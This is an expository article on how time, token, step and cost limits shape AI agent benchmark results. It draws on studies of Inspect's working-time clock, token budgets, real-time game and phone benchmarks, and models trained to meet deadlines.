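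Agents are also easy to copy, so several attempts can run at once. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench doubled from 16.9% to 34.1%. But every copy needs its own hardware. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three agents on one machine with a single GPU, their final submissions were about as good as one agent's. A fair comparison would set eight copies against eight people with eight GPUs, which an employer could also arrange, but at a much higher price.

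Serving speed is a weaker reason to object to time budgets here than in most coding tests. If the agent in the example generated 20 tokens per second instead of 60, it would complete nine 40-minute experiments in eight hours instead of ten. The objection is stronger for tasks such as tuning a GPU kernel, a small program that does one calculation on the chip, where a test may take only seconds. An agent on a slow server could try far fewer ideas per hour on such a task than the same agent on a fast one, while a human's pace would not change.

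## Should a limit count seconds, working time, tokens or steps?

An evaluator who doesn't want serving speed to affect a score can limit tokens, steps or money instead of time. Each choice makes one quantity equal for all agents and lets the others differ.

| Limit on | Equal for all agents | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to end | Generation speed, queues, retries, tool speed |
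| Working time | Time minus recognised waits | Generation speed, tool speed |
| Input and output tokens | Tokens processed | Tokenizer, context length, elapsed time |
| Output tokens | Tokens written | Tokenizer, amount read, elapsed time |
| Steps | Calls to the model | Length of replies, commands per step, elapsed time |
| Cost | Money spent | Prices, discounts for stored input, elapsed time |

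The best unit depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who needs a web shop repaired before it opens cares about clock time, and should test the agent on the service they will actually use. A token budget is better for measuring what a model can do, because the result should not change when the server is busy.

A time limit and a token budget are equivalent if a model only writes text at a steady speed, but Ma and colleagues point out that they differ once the model uses tools.

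A step limit counts a one-line command and 6,000 tokens of reasoning as the same amount of work. An agent can also get more done per step by putting several commands into one script. Late steps use far more tokens than early ones because the scaffold resends a growing context. Published step limits for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, range from 50 to 250. In their own runs, McFadyen and colleagues found that 50 steps used about 473,000 input and output tokens, while 250 steps used about 16 million, or about 34 times as many.

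### What a token budget counts

The same token limit can allow different models different amounts of text, because model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer splits a passage into 600 tokens and a second model's splits it into 720, the second model can write one-sixth less text under the same output-token limit. Speeds in tokens per second are also not directly comparable across tokenizers. At 60 tokens per second, the first model writes the passage in 10 seconds and the second needs 12.

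How a limit counts input tokens makes a much bigger difference. The agent in the earlier example sends an average of 50,000 tokens of context and writes 600 tokens at each step. Suppose the server has cached 49,000 of those input tokens from the previous step. The table shows how many steps a budget of 5 million tokens would allow under four counting rules.

| What counts towards the budget | Tokens charged per step | Steps |
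|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 50,600 | 98 |
| New input, a tenth of stored input, twice the output | 7,100 | 704 |
| A tenth of all input, plus output | 5,600 | 892 |
| Output only | 600 | 8,333 |

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, can apply the rules in the first and last rows or a formula, and UK AISI gives the rule in the third row as an example of a formula. The rule in the second row comes from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their own abilities into cheap programs. It gave each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with each kind of token weighted roughly by its cost. Depending on the rule, a limit reported only as "5 million tokens" could allow anywhere from about a hundred steps to several thousand.

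*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that whether stored input counts toward the token total matters less when the result is a curve. It gave four commercial agents a target of 100 million tokens per task, including stored input, and restarted any agent that stopped early. The context window caps the input of each step, so over a long run the total grows in proportion to the tokens that are new to the server. Excluding stored input therefore moves an agent's curve sideways on a logarithmic token axis without changing its shape. But two agents' curves may move by different distances, for example if one keeps a shorter context, so the counting rule can still change which agent leads at a given budget.

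### How Inspect stops the clock

A working-time limit, which leaves out the time a run spends waiting, is a compromise between a clock and a token budget. According to UK AISI, a run in Inspect is waiting while

- it needs a free connection to the model, or a free slot for a container or a command;
- a request to the model has failed and Inspect is retrying it, including the pause before the retry;
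- a request is held back so that Inspect can send it as part of a batch;
- a person or another model is deciding whether to approve a command;
- a person has yet to answer a question, or an operator has paused the calls to the model.

Inspect's documentation has an example of a 10-minute working limit inside a 30-minute time limit. The table applies these limits to the agent that writes 600 tokens per step and spends 12 seconds per step on everything else.

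| Generation speed | Time spent on refused requests | Steps completed | Run ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens per second | None | 27 | 10 minutes |
| 60 tokens per second | 15 minutes | 27 | 25 minutes |
| 60 tokens per second | 25 minutes | 13 | 30 minutes |
| 20 tokens per second | None | 14 | 10 minutes |

Fifteen minutes of refused requests don't reduce the time the agent has to work, because the working clock stops while requests are refused. With 25 minutes of refusals, the time limit ends the run after five minutes of work. On the slow server, no request fails, but the agent completes only about half as many steps.

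Working time excludes failed requests and queues that Inspect can see, but it includes slow replies that succeed. It probably also includes queues inside the provider's system, since a request that the provider has accepted but not begun to answer looks like any other request in progress. As a result, the limit treats providers differently depending on how they handle heavy traffic. When Anthropic refuses a request to its fast mode, the time lost to retrying doesn't count toward the limit, but when OpenAI answers at standard speed instead of refusing, the extra time does.

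Inspect can't always separate retries from slow replies when it measures working time. It times each successful request through the software that sends it, but for a few services, including Azure AI, Amazon SageMaker and Grok, that time includes any retries the software makes on its own. The same working limit may therefore be slightly stricter for some providers' models than for others.

Working time can also understate how much computing time the agent had. If the agent has started a 40-minute training run in the background and the provider then refuses requests for eight minutes, the training continues while the working clock is stopped, so the agent gets eight minutes of computing that don't count toward its limit. On a research-engineering task, an overloaded provider could therefore help the agent by giving it more training time per working minute.

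When one part of an agent is waiting while another is calling the model or running a command, Inspect counts the time as work. But Inspect can't detect all work, such as commands that an agent inside the container runs on its own, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. For this reason, UK AISI tells evaluators to always set a time limit as well. A time limit also helps because Inspect cancels a run as soon as that limit passes. It checks the working limit only at certain points, such as when the agent calls the model, so a long command can overrun the working limit.

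The rules changed in October 2026, according to AISI's *Changelog* (2026). Version 0.3.281 began to count overlapping waits only once. Version 0.3.283, released six days later, began to count calls and commands as working time even if they run while another part of the agent waits. Under the rule in AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, which lacks this exception, a subagent could work without adding to the working time whenever any other part of the run was waiting. An agent that uses subagents could get more done within the same 10 working minutes in September than in November, so the software version belongs in the report.

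### AISI's test of larger token budgets

Token budgets avoid these problems with clocks, but their size can still determine the result. Besides analysing the cybersecurity data, McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro consist of software tasks, FrontierMath of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many fields. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by physicians.

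Three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ran with the same scaffold. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, each submission returned whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition.

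A run ended when the agent had confirmation that its answer was correct, ran out of tokens, or submitted the same answer at least three times in a row, as determined by a judging model. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual published range to the tested maximum.

| Benchmark | Top of usual range (tokens) | Tested maximum (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
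|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, a rough calculation from the other figures, shows that scores on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath rose by similar amounts for the same proportional increase in budget. The Terminal-Bench gain was 1.3 points from a 37% increase, and the FrontierMath gain was 11.7 points from a tenfold increase. This fits the study's finding that all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached 10 million tokens. Extra tokens added little on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

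The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A curve can be flat because the agent stopped before using its whole budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget could not have helped them. Only 8% ran out of tokens, compared with 34% of the runs without feedback on Terminal-Bench.

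The number of submissions often mattered more than the extra tokens. Counting any correct submission instead of only the first raised scores by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most published set-ups that state a submission limit allow only one. A user who can't check the answers wouldn't get the full benefit of multiple submissions, because they wouldn't know which one to trust.

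### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator who sets a token budget must also decide how to divide it among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pulled ahead |
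|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Short attempts do well on exam questions and medical conversations, where an attempt needs few tokens to reach an answer. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to set up files, run code and read the output before it can finish. On Terminal-Bench, ten attempts did worse than one when the total was under 5 million tokens, because each attempt was too short.

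Newer models gained less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones. On FrontierMath, the three newest models solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. *OWE-Bench* and Brilliantov et al. found similar results for research engineering work lasting hours.

Ten short attempts run at once can use about as many tokens as one long attempt but finish in roughly a tenth of the time. They count about the same against a token budget, and against a cost limit if the prices are the same. An evaluator who limits time has to decide whether ten agents working at once for an hour have used one hour or ten.

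### Turning minutes into tokens

Terminal-Bench limits time and not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate where its limits would fall on a scale of tokens. They used their own runs:

1. They took the leaderboard's time limits, which range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes.
2. For each run, they added up the input and output tokens that the model had used by the moment the time limit would have stopped it.
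3. They averaged these totals over all the tasks and runs of each model.
4. They took the median of the models' averages.

This gave a range from 932,000 tokens, presumably for the 10-minute limit, to 7.3 million for the 3.3-hour limit. The longest limit is 20 times the shortest but corresponds to only eight times as many tokens, probably because many runs ended before 3.3 hours were up.

The conversion depends on how fast AISI's runs were. The agent in the earlier example processes 50,600 tokens per step. In 15 minutes, it processes about 2 million tokens if the model generates 60 tokens per second, but only 1.1 million at 20 tokens per second. An evaluator with slower servers would therefore calculate a lower range for the same models and tasks. The result also depends on the machines that run the commands and on the scaffold, because summarising the context earlier reduces the tokens per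 step. The figure of 7.3 million tokens for 3.3 hours therefore applies to AISI's set-up, not to Terminal-Bench in general.

The 1.3-point gain leaves out the points that an agent loses when it has to stop after 15 minutes, so it doesn't show that Terminal-Bench's time limits hardly matter. McFadyen and colleagues counted the gain from 7.3 million tokens, the estimate for the longest limit, but half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. If the score also rose by 9.2 points per tenfold increase at smaller budgets, going from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens would add about 8 points. This is only a guess, because the curve may well be steeper there. The runs in which Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits by a factor of up to 32 are better evidence about short limits, because they changed the limits directly.

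### Limits that published results don't state

Readers often can't make even a rough conversion, because they don't know what the limits were. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources describing runs of benchmarks in their study, including papers, developers' model documentation and leaderboards. Of these, 77% gave no wall-clock limit and 69% gave no token budget. Limits on steps and on cost were missing from 93%. Almost half didn't give the number of answers the agent could submit.

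The 77% figure overstates how common time limits are. Fourteen sources count as stating one, but eight of these describe FrontierMath tests that only limited a single tool call, to 30 seconds. The other six report limits on the whole run, and all six concern Terminal-Bench, which sets the time limits itself. None of the sources on SWE-Bench Pro gives a time limit, and only two give a step limit.

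Leaving a limit unreported isn't always a problem. A source may use the benchmark's standard rules without repeating them, and a time limit matters little when a model answers an exam question in a single reply. But when agents work for hours, a score is hard to interpret without its limits. On SWE-Bench Pro, a reader usually can't tell whether a model had a limit of 50 steps, 250 steps or no limit at all.

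### Two limits at once

When evaluators combine limits, the run ends at whichever is reached first. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) allowed 3,600 seconds, 1 million tokens of input and output, and 200 messages. It also announced a maximum of 200 tool calls, but noted that this limit could never end a run because every tool call adds to the message count.

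Serving speed can determine which limit ends a run. Suppose that at each step, an agent under these limits sends 10,000 tokens of context, writes 600 tokens and spends 12 seconds on everything else. At 60 tokens per second, it reaches the token limit after 94 steps and about 34 minutes. At 20 tokens per second, it reaches the one-hour limit after 85 steps. The agent completes nine fewer steps on the slower server, and time ends its run instead of tokens. Unless the evaluator records why each run ended, readers can't tell from the score which limit applied.

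A mathematics benchmark released in September 2026 limits both money and working time. The agent must prove or disprove 68 open conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended when the agent succeeded or reached either $300 or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, after 15 and 16 hours, and the other models resolved none.

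All of Astra's 66 failed attempts ended at the $300 money limit. The successful attempts cost about $15 per hour, and at that rate an attempt would reach the money limit after roughly 20 hours. It would have to run more than three times as slowly to reach the 72-hour time limit first. The time limit here is a safeguard against runs that hang, and serving speed probably did not affect Astra's score.

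OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to end at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Astra had resolved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score because the run cost $405 at the real prices, over the $300 limit. If OpenAI had charged the same for Astra as for Sol, the same run would have counted as a success.

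A cost limit can also penalise faster serving. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice the standard rate, so a fixed budget would buy only half as many tokens. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the benchmark charges each model at its standard prices, which would avoid this penalty.

Storing earlier input has an even larger effect on how much a fixed sum can buy. In a sample price list in Inspect's documentation, a million tokens cost $2 as new input, $2.50 as input that the server stores for later, 10 cents as stored input and $10 as output. For the agent with 50,000 tokens of context, a step costs 1.3 cents if the server has already stored 49,000 of them. If the request goes to a machine that hasn't stored those tokens, and the agent pays the new-input price for all 50,000, the step costs 10.6 cents. A $2 limit would allow 149 steps at the lower cost and 18 at the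 higher one.

Even with a fixed price, one attempt is a poor guide to how much money or time a conjecture takes. Astra disproved one conjecture six times across the benchmark run and further attempts with varying budgets and set-ups. These disproofs cost between $47 and $271 and took 5 to 19 hours. Only two of the six attempts would have succeeded with a limit of $100.

### What to report

To repeat a result, another evaluator has to be able to set the same limits and check whether the conditions were similar. For that, a report should state

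- every limit, its unit, and the share of runs that each limit ended;
- for time, when the clock starts and stops, and for working time, what counts as waiting and which software version measured it;
- for tokens, whether input, stored input and reasoning count, and with what weights;
- for cost, the prices, their date and whether stored input was cheaper;
- whether the agent knew its limits, and whether unfinished work could still pass;
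- the number of attempts and submissions, and what feedback the agent received;
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, the provider, the service tier and the dates of the runs;
- the time to first token and the generation speed, with their spread, and how many runs shared the service;
- the scaffold and its version, including how it shortens the context;
- the machine that ran the commands, and the time limit for each command.

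Most of this fits into a short table. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* lists its limits and states that the grader scores whatever the agent has submitted by the deadline and that a single command may take at most two-thirds of the hour. The agent is told its time, token and message limits. The paper also specifies the GPU, the number of processor cores and the memory.

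Which activities count towards a time limit can matter when the limit is short. Pinchuk specifies that the 240 seconds in *TML-bench* include reading the task, training and writing the final file, but not the scoring afterwards. If scoring took a minute and counted towards the limit, the agent would lose a quarter of its time.

Evaluators are most likely to leave out generation speed, but they can usually calculate it from the time stamps in their logs, as Wiedmann and colleagues did. In their study, a model's speed varied between runs with a standard deviation of 16% to 26% of the average, both on their own server and on Anthropic's. Reporting only the average would hide this variation, which affects how many steps fit within a time limit. For the agent with a 15-minute limit and an average speed of 60 tokens per second, a run that is 25% slower has room for 35 steps, and one that is 25%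 faster has room for 45.

Even complete timing data may not be comparable between laboratories. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) ran its models on two kinds of AI chip, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3. It warns against comparing times across the two platforms, because the machines also differed in processors, memory and storage, which affect how long the agent's tools take to run.

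Publishing success rates for a range of limits makes a result less dependent on the evaluator's choice of limit. Zhou and colleagues re-scored 6,848 attempts per system at 17 shorter time limits, up to 9,300 seconds. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same approach for tokens and plot a curve of success against tokens used. A reader with only a tenth of the token budget can use such a curve to estimate the success rate, as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit.

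If the evaluator also publishes the tokens and time used in each step, others can re-score the runs in whichever unit they need. Adamczewski and Bloom used records like these to work out what Astra's attempts had really cost. But they could not correct for how the wrong prices had influenced the agent, which could look up its remaining budget. When it had spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left.

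## Can agents act in time when the task does not wait for them?

A software repair task does not change while the model writes, so being slow hurts an agent only if it runs out of time. In other tasks, a message may arrive, a price may move or a button may disappear while the model is writing, and an action that was right when the agent last looked may be wrong by the time it takes effect. A slow agent can fail such a task within seconds, even without a time limit.

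*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake, in which the player steers a snake that never stops moving. The snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer. Turning left was safe when the agent received the state of the board. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved on, so it turned into a piece of decoy food and died.

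Pan and colleagues call the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect the "action age". It includes generation time, network delays and any wait for the game's next move. Under a time limit on the whole run, an agent can make up for one slow step with several fast ones, but when the environment keeps changing while the agent works, one late action at the wrong moment is often enough to fail.

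Most agent benchmarks do not test whether agents can act in time. In nine of the 14 benchmarks that Pan and colleagues compare with their own, the environment never changes while the model is responding.

### A simulated phone with two clocks

Meta's *ARE* (2025) presents Gaia2, a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messaging and shopping. Its 160 Time scenarios last up to five minutes each. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent has tools to read the simulated clock and to wait.

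*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the benchmark, explains that the grader accepts a timed action from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. The cab order therefore has to come between 175 and 205 seconds after the message. Suppose the agent needs three more steps after sending the message: one to start a three-minute wait, one to read the replies and one to order the cab. If the model takes 5 seconds per step, the order comes after 195 seconds and passes. If it takes 15 seconds per step, the order comes after 225 seconds and fails. The slower agent could still pass if it allowed for its own delay and waited only 150 seconds.

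Other scenarios require an immediate reaction, which the grader accepts up to 27 seconds after the event. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write at most 1,350 tokens in that time, across all the steps leading to the action. The scaffold also delivers new messages only between steps, so an agent in the middle of a long reply has to finish it before it can react.

Gaia2 can run these scenarios in two timing modes. In the default mode, the simulated clock stops while the model generates a reply, then jumps forward by the time the reply took. In "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, regardless of how long the model needed. The model, tasks and grading are the same in both modes, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the delay lowered the score.

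Inference time greatly lowered the scores of slow models. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed none of the Time scenarios in the default mode and 34.4% in instant mode. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, so GPT-5 overtook it in instant mode. *ARE* reports smaller gains for models that reply faster, such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The next table compares default-mode scores on the Time scenarios with scores on Gaia2's Execution scenarios, where the agent must make a long series of changes, such as updating many contacts.

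| Model | Execution | Time (default mode) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |

More reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's score on Execution but reduced its Time score to zero. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, did better on Time than any version of GPT-5. Thinking did not hurt Sonnet in the same way. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more in each step but took fewer steps, which may explain the difference.

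Even in instant mode, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the Time scenarios. Some of these scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, which is difficult or impossible with a scaffold that makes one tool call at a time. The other failures presumably come from the model's decisions, such as ordering the cab even though someone has replied.

Meta also ran agents in real time, without stopping the clock during requests. Commercial models scored lower, largely because their providers often rejected requests that exceeded the rate limit. *ARE* leaves these results out because nobody could reproduce them. It argues that an evaluation should measure a model's decisions and inference speed, but not infrastructure failures.

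The default clock puts this into practice. Like Inspect's working-time limit, it excludes time lost to repeated server errors but counts slow replies that succeed. But inference speed depends only partly on the model, so a default-mode score applies to a model on a particular service at a particular time.

### Games that keep running

Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and a real clock. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Tetris and Snake. The model reads a text description of the game and chooses an action, and the previous action continues until the new one arrives. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the agent gets towards a fixed target.

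OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds per reply on average, and Jev took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, meaning it scores a list of possible actions instead of composing an answer. The table compares the two models' average scores across the six games when the game paused for each reply, when it kept running, and when it ran faster than normal.

| Game clock | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
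| Paused during replies | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the game paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six games, but it could barely play while the game was running. In Snake, its median reply took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times. It collected about one piece of food in ten games. Four other models had the same score, so a snake probably collects about this much without useful steering.

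A game that runs twice as fast is, for the agent, much like a server that takes twice as long to reply, so the last rows of the table are an indirect test of serving speed. Jev lost half its score when the clock ran twice as fast, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score was already so low that it could not fall any further. GPT-6.1 Sol would have to reply about 21 times as fast to answer within one move of the snake, a larger gain than the 14-fold faster decoding that OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. A smaller speed-up would help a model like Jev but might make no visible difference to one as slow as GPT-6.1 Sol.

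Speed alone was not enough either. JevK5 4B, a small decision model, replied in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while StartLux 27B took 0.8 seconds and scored highest, at 16.6. The average reply time can also hide the delays that matter most. In Temple, a running game where the player can hit an obstacle within half a second, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median reply time of 0.6 seconds, but one reply in twenty took about 8 seconds or more.

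The controls that a benchmark offers also affect how much delay matters. In Bird, where the player flaps to fly through gaps between pipes, the agent chooses a schedule of flaps that continues until it chooses another. Jev scored 7.1 with the game running and 6.9 with it paused. Pan and colleagues suggest that planning ahead this way may reduce the effect of an agent's delay, though they didn't test this separately.

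A slow model can also help between games, when there is no time pressure. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failed games, test corrections in paused games and write short instructions for Jev. One instruction for Mario was to allow for the action age when timing a jump. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although its weights hadn't changed and GPT-6.1 Sol took no part in the scored games. Much of Jev's difficulty in the running games therefore had causes other than a lack of speed.

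### Counting chances instead of seconds

An agent that clicks a button just before it disappears gets the same pass as one that clicks at once. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, propose a measure that would distinguish them, which they call critical-window slack:

slack = (R − r + 1) ÷ R

Here R is the number of times the benchmark lets the agent observe the screen and act while the button is still there, and r is the number of the attempt on which the agent takes the correct action. If the agent never acts correctly in time, the slack is zero.

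Suppose a download link stays on the screen for five such opportunities. An agent that clicks it on the first has a slack of 1. One that closes an advertisement first and clicks the link on the second has a slack of (5 − 2 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. One that clicks it on the fifth has a slack of 0.2 and would have failed after one more wasted action.

The measure doesn't depend on the hardware, because it counts opportunities rather than seconds. For the same reason, it can't show whether the agent would succeed on a real website. An agent that needs a minute for each action can have a slack of 1 on a link that would have vanished from the real site after ten seconds. Dong and colleagues therefore ask benchmark developers to report how often agents miss deadlines in real time, to plot success against the length of the deadline, and to state the hardware and computing limits. They report no such measurements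 themselves.

An evaluator could draw such a curve for the download link by leaving it on the screen and re-scoring the finished runs at different deadlines. This works only if nothing else changes before the click. In Snake, each late turn changes the board that the agent sees next, so the evaluator has to run the game again at every speed, as Pan and colleagues did.

### Can an agent tell how long it is taking?

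A person with two minutes left can give up on a careful plan and do something simpler, but a language model's input doesn't show how many seconds have passed unless the scaffold adds that information. Even a model that could count its own tokens could not calculate the elapsed time, because it has no measure of how fast the server is generating them.

Ma and colleagues, who varied tool delays in text games, also tested whether models can meet a stated deadline. The models answered mathematics problems from MATH and AIME and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The prompt gave the time limit in seconds, and the model could call a timer to check how much time it had used. The strictest limit was three-quarters of the time measured in a trial run without a limit, so a model working at its usual pace would normally be late.

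The table shows how often models finished on time in that condition and how often they called the timer at least once. AIME is the harder of the two sets.

| Model | AIME: on time | AIME: used timer | MATH: on time | MATH: used timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 10.0% | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
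| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3% | 100% | 56.0% | 100% |

Some models rarely checked the timer. DeepSeek-V3.2 always checked it but still missed the deadline on two-thirds of the AIME questions, so checking the time is not enough to ensure that a model meets a deadline. When Ma and colleagues raised the time allowed, the Qwen models barely lengthened their reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, however, did better work in *OWE-Bench* when told it had eight hours instead of four. Newer models may pace themselves better, or pacing may be easier over hours than over seconds.

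Ma and colleagues trained TimelyLM-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B, to use the time it is given. They first trained it on a million worked answers written under various deadlines, along with examples from games and data science. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a late answer earned nothing and a correct answer on time earned a bonus that grew with the share of the time used. Using half the time earned 71% of the bonus, and using all of it earned the full bonus. During reinforcement learning, they also multiplied the reported generation time by varying amounts to imitate faster and slower machines, so the model couldn't simply learn how long a certain number of tokens takes.

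The training made the model finish on time much more often but did not always make it more accurate. If the AIME set had 30 questions, which would fit the percentages, the number TimelyLM finished on time rose from 9 to 16, but the number it got right rose only from 8 to 10. On the easier MATH problems, most answers that arrived on time were correct, and accuracy rose from 42% to 52%.

The worked answers account for most of the gain, raising the on-time rate on AIME to 46.7% on their own. When Ma and colleagues followed them with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, the rate fell back to 33.3%, so ordinary training can undo the improvement. The bonus for using more time is suitable for a hard problem with a fixed deadline, but less so for a user who wants the answer as soon as possible.

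TimelyLM also improved greatly in the text games and machine-learning tasks. In *Detective*, for example, its score rose from 54 to 88 points. These gains are weaker evidence of pacing, because Ma and colleagues had trained it on all four test games.

### Training an agent in a world that moves

An agent has to pace itself differently in a game than on an exam question, because the right amount of thought changes from moment to moment. An agent controlling a frog, for example, has time to plan a route while the frog is on a safe bank, but has to jump immediately when the frog is in front of a lorry.

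Researchers can measure time in tokens instead of seconds, so that the speed of the server or hardware doesn't affect the results. In the games used by *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), for example, the world can advance each time the model has written a certain number of tokens. The study handled time pressure by running two processes in parallel, one that keeps planning and one that reacts quickly.

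Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used the same kind of clock to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to think and when to act. They started with a version trained on games that wait for the player, then changed the training in three ways. The game kept running, the model received new observations in the middle of its reasoning, and the pace rose gradually from one move every 1,600 tokens. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above and shows the reward earned in Snake.

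| Training | 200 tokens per move | 100 tokens per move | 50 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Pace rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The table also shows roughly how much a faster server would help. If the snake moves once per second, the last column corresponds to a server that generates 50 tokens per second, and the first column corresponds to one that generates 200. With the original training, a server four times as fast would raise the reward only from 0.02 to 0.16. With all three changes, the model earned 0.85 at the slower speed.

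A very fast server would also solve the problem, because the model could then finish its usual reasoning before each move. Training helped less on a version of Snake that the model hadn't practised, where the fully trained model earned 0.60 at 50 tokens per move. But reasoning was still useful under time pressure, since across both games the fully trained model did better than one trained to act without reasoning, even at the fastest pace.

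### Is a late answer the fault of the server?

If GPT-5 can pass a third of the Time scenarios when its delay doesn't count, it seems unfair to say it can't do any of them. Its provider could buy faster chips or reserve more capacity, and the score would improve without any change to the model. On this view, a test of the model should exclude the delay, which belongs in a separate test of the service.

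The objection is right that a zero in the default mode doesn't show a lack of judgement. But the delay also depends on how much the model writes before it acts, which has little to do with the server. Under the same clock, GPT-5 passed 5.2% of the Time scenarios with minimal reasoning and none with high reasoning. Schneider and colleagues' results show the effect of the model's own output even more clearly, because their clock counts only tokens.

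Instant mode also assumes a speed that perhaps no current service can provide. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens before an action would need to generate more than 2,000 tokens per second to act within a second, well over twice the top speed advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol. The instant score is therefore better read as an upper limit on what faster serving could achieve than as a forecast.

In one Gaia2 scenario, a user standing in a queue needs to know how many glasses to buy for a party. A correct number is useless if it arrives after the user has paid, whether the model or the server caused the delay. For this user, even the default mode's scores are too high, because that mode leaves out the refused requests that lowered scores in Meta's real-time runs.

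An evaluator testing an assistant for such work should therefore count refused requests against it. Someone comparing models also needs the score with the clock stopped, because it shows whether faster serving could help at all. An evaluator who tests a model only at its highest reasoning setting may report that it can't meet a deadline that it could sometimes meet on the same server by thinking less.

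## Why does a time horizon in human hours not say what a model does on faster or slower hardware?

Unlike real-time tests such as Gaia2, METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress stated in hours, does not count a model's delays against it. A horizon of 12 hours means that a model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The horizon would be the same whether the model took 30 minutes or a whole day.

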